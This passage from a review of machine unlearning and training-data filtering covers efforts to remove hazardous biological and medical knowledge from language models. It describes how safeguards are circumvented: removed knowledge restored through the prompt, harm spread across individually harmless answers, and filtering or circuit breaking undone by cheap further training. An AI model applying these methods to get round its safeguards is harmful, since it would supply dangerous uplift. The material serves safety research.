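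A company that runs a model on its own servers can log users' questions, as the operator of a statistical database does, and look for users who are piecing together a deleted fact from several answers. As with a database, users can get around this by sharing answers or combining them with information from elsewhere. Once the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can download the model and question it without the company knowing, so the company can no longer refuse the question that completes an inference. If it later deletes a fact and publishes a new version, it also can't recall copies of the old one.

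## 2024 to 2026: removing hazardous knowledge while keeping the science behind it

Developers who remove hazardous knowledge from a model, such as how to make a biological weapon, want the model to still understand the related biology and chemistry. Deciding what to delete is harder than with a personal fact, because no single person or document defines where the hazardous knowledge begins.

### Where the target ends

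Some training data are so harmful or so easy to misuse that a developer can leave them out. But Bogen and colleagues point out that many risks come from combining material that is innocuous or has legitimate uses, such as high-school chemistry.

Retraining from scratch is a poor standard of comparison because someone must first decide which documents to leave out, and no clear boundary separates hazardous knowledge from the science behind it. The know-how survives if they leave out too few documents, but the model loses science the developer wanted to keep if they leave out too many. Officials face a similar difficulty in deciding how many harmless items a collection can contain before it should be classified.

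The danger also depends on what the user already knows. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who has found a recipe elsewhere and needs a model only to explain the parts they don't understand. Another user might lack only one harmless detail about a chemical reaction. The model could help both without containing the recipe.

### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

In *UnUnlearning*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that even perfect removal would not be enough. A language model can often learn a new concept or task from a description in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A user can put removed knowledge back through this ability, called in-context learning, and they call the result "ununlearning".

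In their tiger example, the user could tell the model that a "foo" is a big striped cat and then ask about foos. The model doesn't need the word "tiger" or any text about tigers. In the notation of deep unlearning, removing the facts $U$ may stop the target $k$ from following from what the model kept, but the user can add facts $C$ in the prompt:

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R) \quad\text{but}\quad k \in \Omega((K \setminus U) \cup C, R).$$

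The developer can try to check the first condition, but can't check every $C$ that a user might supply.

A better unlearning method wouldn't solve this. Unlearning can at best match never having trained on tigers, and a model never trained on them can still reason about foos. Shumailov and colleagues therefore conclude that developers also need filters that check prompts and answers. They expect these filters to have limits too, because whether a text is harmful can depend on its context. As with query auditing, refusals can also leak information, in this case about which recipes are dangerous.

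Their paper makes this argument without measuring how often ununlearning works. The user has to know enough to write the description, and the model has to reason well enough to use it. A user who can describe a tiger accurately may have little left to learn from the model. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that even frontier reasoning models could not fully apply a structure they had learned from a prompt, although many did much better than open-weight models.

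### Removing data and controlling outputs

Bogen and colleagues stress that neither removing data nor controlling outputs can replace the other. CommonCanvas, an image generator, is a real case similar to their Spiderman example. It can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, although its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences. Those images included people's own photographs of the character.

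Controlling outputs has a different drawback. A filter has to detect what it blocks, so the system must contain some knowledge of the topic even if the model has none. A filter, like a log of users' questions, also offers no protection once the developer publishes the weights.

Removed material can also return through the rest of the system. Many current systems let a model search documents, use other software and store notes from earlier conversations. Xu and colleagues warn that deleted information may survive in those documents, the other software or the notes, so testing the model alone can't show that the whole system has lost it.

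Many tests of unlearning use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are fairly harmless but related to hazardous knowledge. Bogen and colleagues object that this format doesn't let a user supply missing information and reason with the model. A low score therefore shows that the model can't answer unaided, but not how well it would answer if given the right document.

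### Inference from scattered training data

A model might also recover a removed fact during training, without help from a user. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this with harmless secrets in *Connecting the Dots*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on distances and directions between known cities and five places identified only by code names, such as "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres.

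The examples identify the place only when combined. The distance from Sydney puts City 50337 on a circle around Sydney. The distance from another city gives a second circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which point is right. Treutlein and colleagues used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't pick a close neighbour, and added small errors to the distances.

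They trained ten copies of the model, with 5,045 examples for each hidden place. They then tested the copies on questions unlike any in the training data, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning before the answer. The models correctly identified the city behind a code name 56% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible cities. They assigned an average probability of 57% to the correct local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

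When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead, GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the task. This model was much better at combining the evidence through training than from a prompt, although the researchers had not tried to get the best results from prompting.

The models were less reliable on other tasks. After training on inputs and outputs of hidden arithmetic functions, GPT-3.5 could often state a simple rule such as "add 14", but it struggled with rules that combined multiplication and addition. When the data mixed two functions without naming either, GPT-3.5 did only somewhat better than the baseline. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

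Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences about dangerous topics, because those would require much more complex reasoning. The training data in their experiments contained thousands of examples about each secret and little else, whereas real clues would be scattered among irrelevant documents. The models had also already learned about Paris and only had to connect it to a code name, but a model that had never been trained on a hazardous procedure would have to construct it.

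Later studies found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to choose risky options and could then report "I am risky", although nobody had told them so. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it lived in that century. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models used facts from earlier training to interpret examples they saw later. None of these results involves recovering a hazardous procedure. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now far behind the best models, so their failures are weak evidence about what a current model could infer.

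### Harm spread over harmless answers

A model that still has hazardous knowledge may refuse dangerous questions but answer harmless ones that together reveal the same information. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, argue that safety tests miss this because they judge each answer separately. They compare such tests to early attempts to protect privacy by removing names, and propose measuring what an attacker learns from all the answers combined.

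Let $q$ be a question whose answer the developer wants to withhold, $a$ a forbidden answer to it, and $h$ the attacker's record of the conversation. If $p(a \mid q)$ is the attacker's confidence in $a$ beforehand and $p(a \mid h,q)$ the confidence afterwards, the leakage is

$$\sum_a p(a \mid h,q)\,\log \frac{p(a \mid h,q)}{p(a \mid q)},$$

where the sum covers only forbidden answers. The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become, and the factor in front of it gives more weight to conclusions that the attacker now finds likely. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with logarithms to base 2, the first counts as 2.85 bits and the second as only 0.03. An attacker who becomes confident in a harmless wrong answer doesn't add to the total.

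Suppose a system keeps the expected leakage from any single answer below a limit $\varepsilon$. Glukhov and colleagues prove that for $k$ answers,

$$\text{total leakage} \le k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j,$$

where $D_j$ measures how strongly answer $j$ depends on the earlier ones, given the fact the attacker wants. If the answers are independent in this sense, the losses simply add up, as they do under differential privacy.

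The extra terms matter when answers reveal more together than they do separately. Suppose a secret is "yes" if two harmless yes-or-no answers agree and "no" if they differ, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Either answer alone leaks nothing, because the attacker still has a 50% chance of guessing the secret. Both together reveal it, which is a leak of one bit. Here $\varepsilon$ is zero and the whole leak comes from $D_2$, so a system that checks each answer alone would miss it.

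A system can enforce the limit by giving the real answer only some of the time and returning an empty one otherwise. If the worst possible answer would leak 2 bits and the limit is 0.1 bits, the system can give real answers only 5% of the time, which makes it only 5% as useful to honest users. To keep ten independent answers within the same total, it would have to give real answers only 0.5% of the time.

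Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every system of this kind. If $V$ is the information an honest user gets from a reply, then

$$V \le \varepsilon + \min\,[\,H(\text{user's answer} \mid \text{attacker's answer}) + N\,].$$

The first term in the brackets is how uncertain someone who knew the answer to the attacker's question would still be about the answer to the honest user's question. $N$ is the information the reply gives an attacker about harmless conclusions. The minimum is over all forbidden questions and all attackers the developer considers. If a student and an attacker want the same fact, the first term is zero, so the student can learn hardly more than the attacker unless the reply mainly supports harmless conclusions. If the student asks about something unrelated, the bound allows a useful reply.

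This quantifies the tradeoff in keeping dual-use knowledge, but a developer can't easily calculate it because, as with databases, they would have to list the forbidden questions and make assumptions about what attackers already believe.

### Models that never saw the material

A developer can filter the training data instead of removing knowledge from a finished model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biological topics related to WMDP. Their strict filter dropped every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. For the final phase, a more lenient version had a classifier review these documents and dropped 5.0% of the data, compared with 9.4% under the strict filter.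 The classifier added less than 1% to the training computation.

They tested the models on WMDP's biology questions. They found that always picking the longest of the four answers would get 46% right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. The researchers found no loss in performance on unrelated subjects.

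The filtered models kept plenty of general science but did not work out the missing facts from it. This is evidence against easy rederivation, but only for these models, which were small, had no training in following instructions or reasoning step by step, and had to answer immediately. Even the unfiltered model got only about half of the original WMDP questions right.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge with further training. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. They also wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who had the summary of a certain scientific paper. The table shows how each defence did alone:

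| What the attacker does | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on related papers | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Trains the model on Wikipedia articles | No change | Fails quickly |
| Puts the relevant summary in the prompt | Fails | Resists |
| Trains the model and supplies the summary | Fails | Fails |

Given the summary, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered one did. *UnUnlearning* predicted this return of knowledge through context, but here the summary contained the answer, so the models had to find it rather than derive it. The two defences together protected against either attack alone, but not against both attacks combined.

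The researchers also trained models on false information about the topic. This often raised the models' scores instead of lowering them, perhaps because text that merely sounds biological helps a model spot plausible answers.

### Removing a field and keeping its neighbour

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried a harder version of the task, removing medical knowledge while keeping biology. They filtered out individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents, because a model can learn a lot from a few sentences in an otherwise harmless text. For example, GPT-2, an earlier model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

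Removing tokens harmed knowledge of biology less than removing documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest token-filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology. An unfiltered model could match their predictions of medical text with about one 7,000th of the computing power, compared with about one 30th for document-filtered models.

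The filtered models improved at medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered models, so the gap between them widened. It should have narrowed if larger models were better at reconstructing medicine from biology. The largest model was tiny by current standards, so this doesn't settle what happens in a model that can reason at length.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They withheld viral proteins from training and tested how well models of different sizes predicted the effects of mutations. As unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their scores for viral proteins rose by 0.196 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with experiments. Filtered models' scores rose by 0.071,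 or 36% as much, though the estimate is uncertain (13% to 60%). For other proteins, filtered models improved as much as unfiltered ones.

The models thus recovered some knowledge about viral proteins from the proteins that remained, though how much depended on what they had to predict. In the larger models, filtering did less harm to predictions of a viral protein's stability than to predictions of its fitness, or how well it does its job. A likely reason is that the physics of stability is much the same for all proteins. One family of viruses accounted for most of the losses.

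Further training on the withheld proteins restored the lost performance and cost at most about 80 dollars in computing, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable training text could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than 100 dollars.

Even then, much of that text might contribute little. *Bergson* (2026) describes an experiment that restored some of the missing knowledge to a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model and traced which tokens had helped. Leaving out the most influential 10% of tokens hurt the model's performance 21 times as much as leaving out a random 10%. A precise filter might therefore keep that knowledge out of a model while removing less of the surrounding science.

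Developers' filters vary in what they cover. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering out sensitive personal information and sexually explicit material, but leaves filters for individual kinds of harm to future work.

### What reasoning can recover

These results suggest that removal is weakest where the missing knowledge follows from general principles. If a model knows arithmetic, it can still work out the answer to a multiplication that was deleted from its training data. A model that reasons better can recover more knowledge this way, even if the developer removes the same documents.

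Other facts are arbitrary, such as the deleted phone number that Bogen and colleagues give as an example. A model that has learned the format of phone numbers might generate the right one, but it can't distinguish that number from millions of others. If nothing the model retained helps identify the number, better reasoning won't recover it, although a user can still supply it in a prompt.

Many scientific facts lie between these extremes because people learn them by experiment. Bogen and colleagues note that a model can propose a new drug, but nobody can be sure the drug is safe without laboratory tests and trials. A model that has lost the results of an experiment may narrow down the possibilities without knowing which is right. Which facts require an experiment can change, since the protein models predicted part of what researchers would otherwise have to measure.

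O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. When other researchers filtered toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. Their hypothesis fits the results so far.

### Removal as an added cost

Removing hazardous knowledge may be worthwhile even if a determined expert can reverse it. To misuse a filtered model, someone has to find the missing material, recognise which parts are relevant, and either put them in a prompt or train the model on them. Each step takes time or skill that an unfiltered model might have made unnecessary.

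Computing power is unlikely to be an attacker's main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can run a hundred steps of further training can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than 200,000 dollars, and those are relatively harmless substitutes for real hazardous material. But nobody has established how much data an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be. Filtering also does little to hinder an attacker if the withheld material is easy to download, as protein sequences often are.

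It also matters whether people lack the dangerous document or the understanding needed to use it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little by looking up dangerous information with a search tool, because a person could use the same tool. This argument is less convincing for someone who has a recipe but can't follow it. A filtered model that is good at explaining scientific papers might give that person the help they need.

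Scores on knowledge tests don't measure what people can do with a model, so they can't settle whether the removal worked. A better test would give three groups of non-experts a harmless task about as difficult as the hazardous one. One group would have only ordinary search tools, another would have search tools and a filtered model, and the third would have search tools and an unfiltered model. If the group with the filtered model did no better than the group with search alone, while the group with the unfiltered model did much better, the removal would have worked. If both groups with models did equally well, it would have achieved little. The researchers would also have to record how long participants took, because a delay can matter even if they eventually succeed, and repeat the test with participants who already had relevant documents.

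Some developers already run part of such a comparison. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes studies of how much the model helps people, alongside WMDP and other automated tests. Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns "material uplift beyond what is available through public tools or research" that would enable a non-expert to produce and use such a weapon. These evaluations measure the risk of the whole model. To measure the benefit of removal, Amazon would also need a version trained without the hazardous material.
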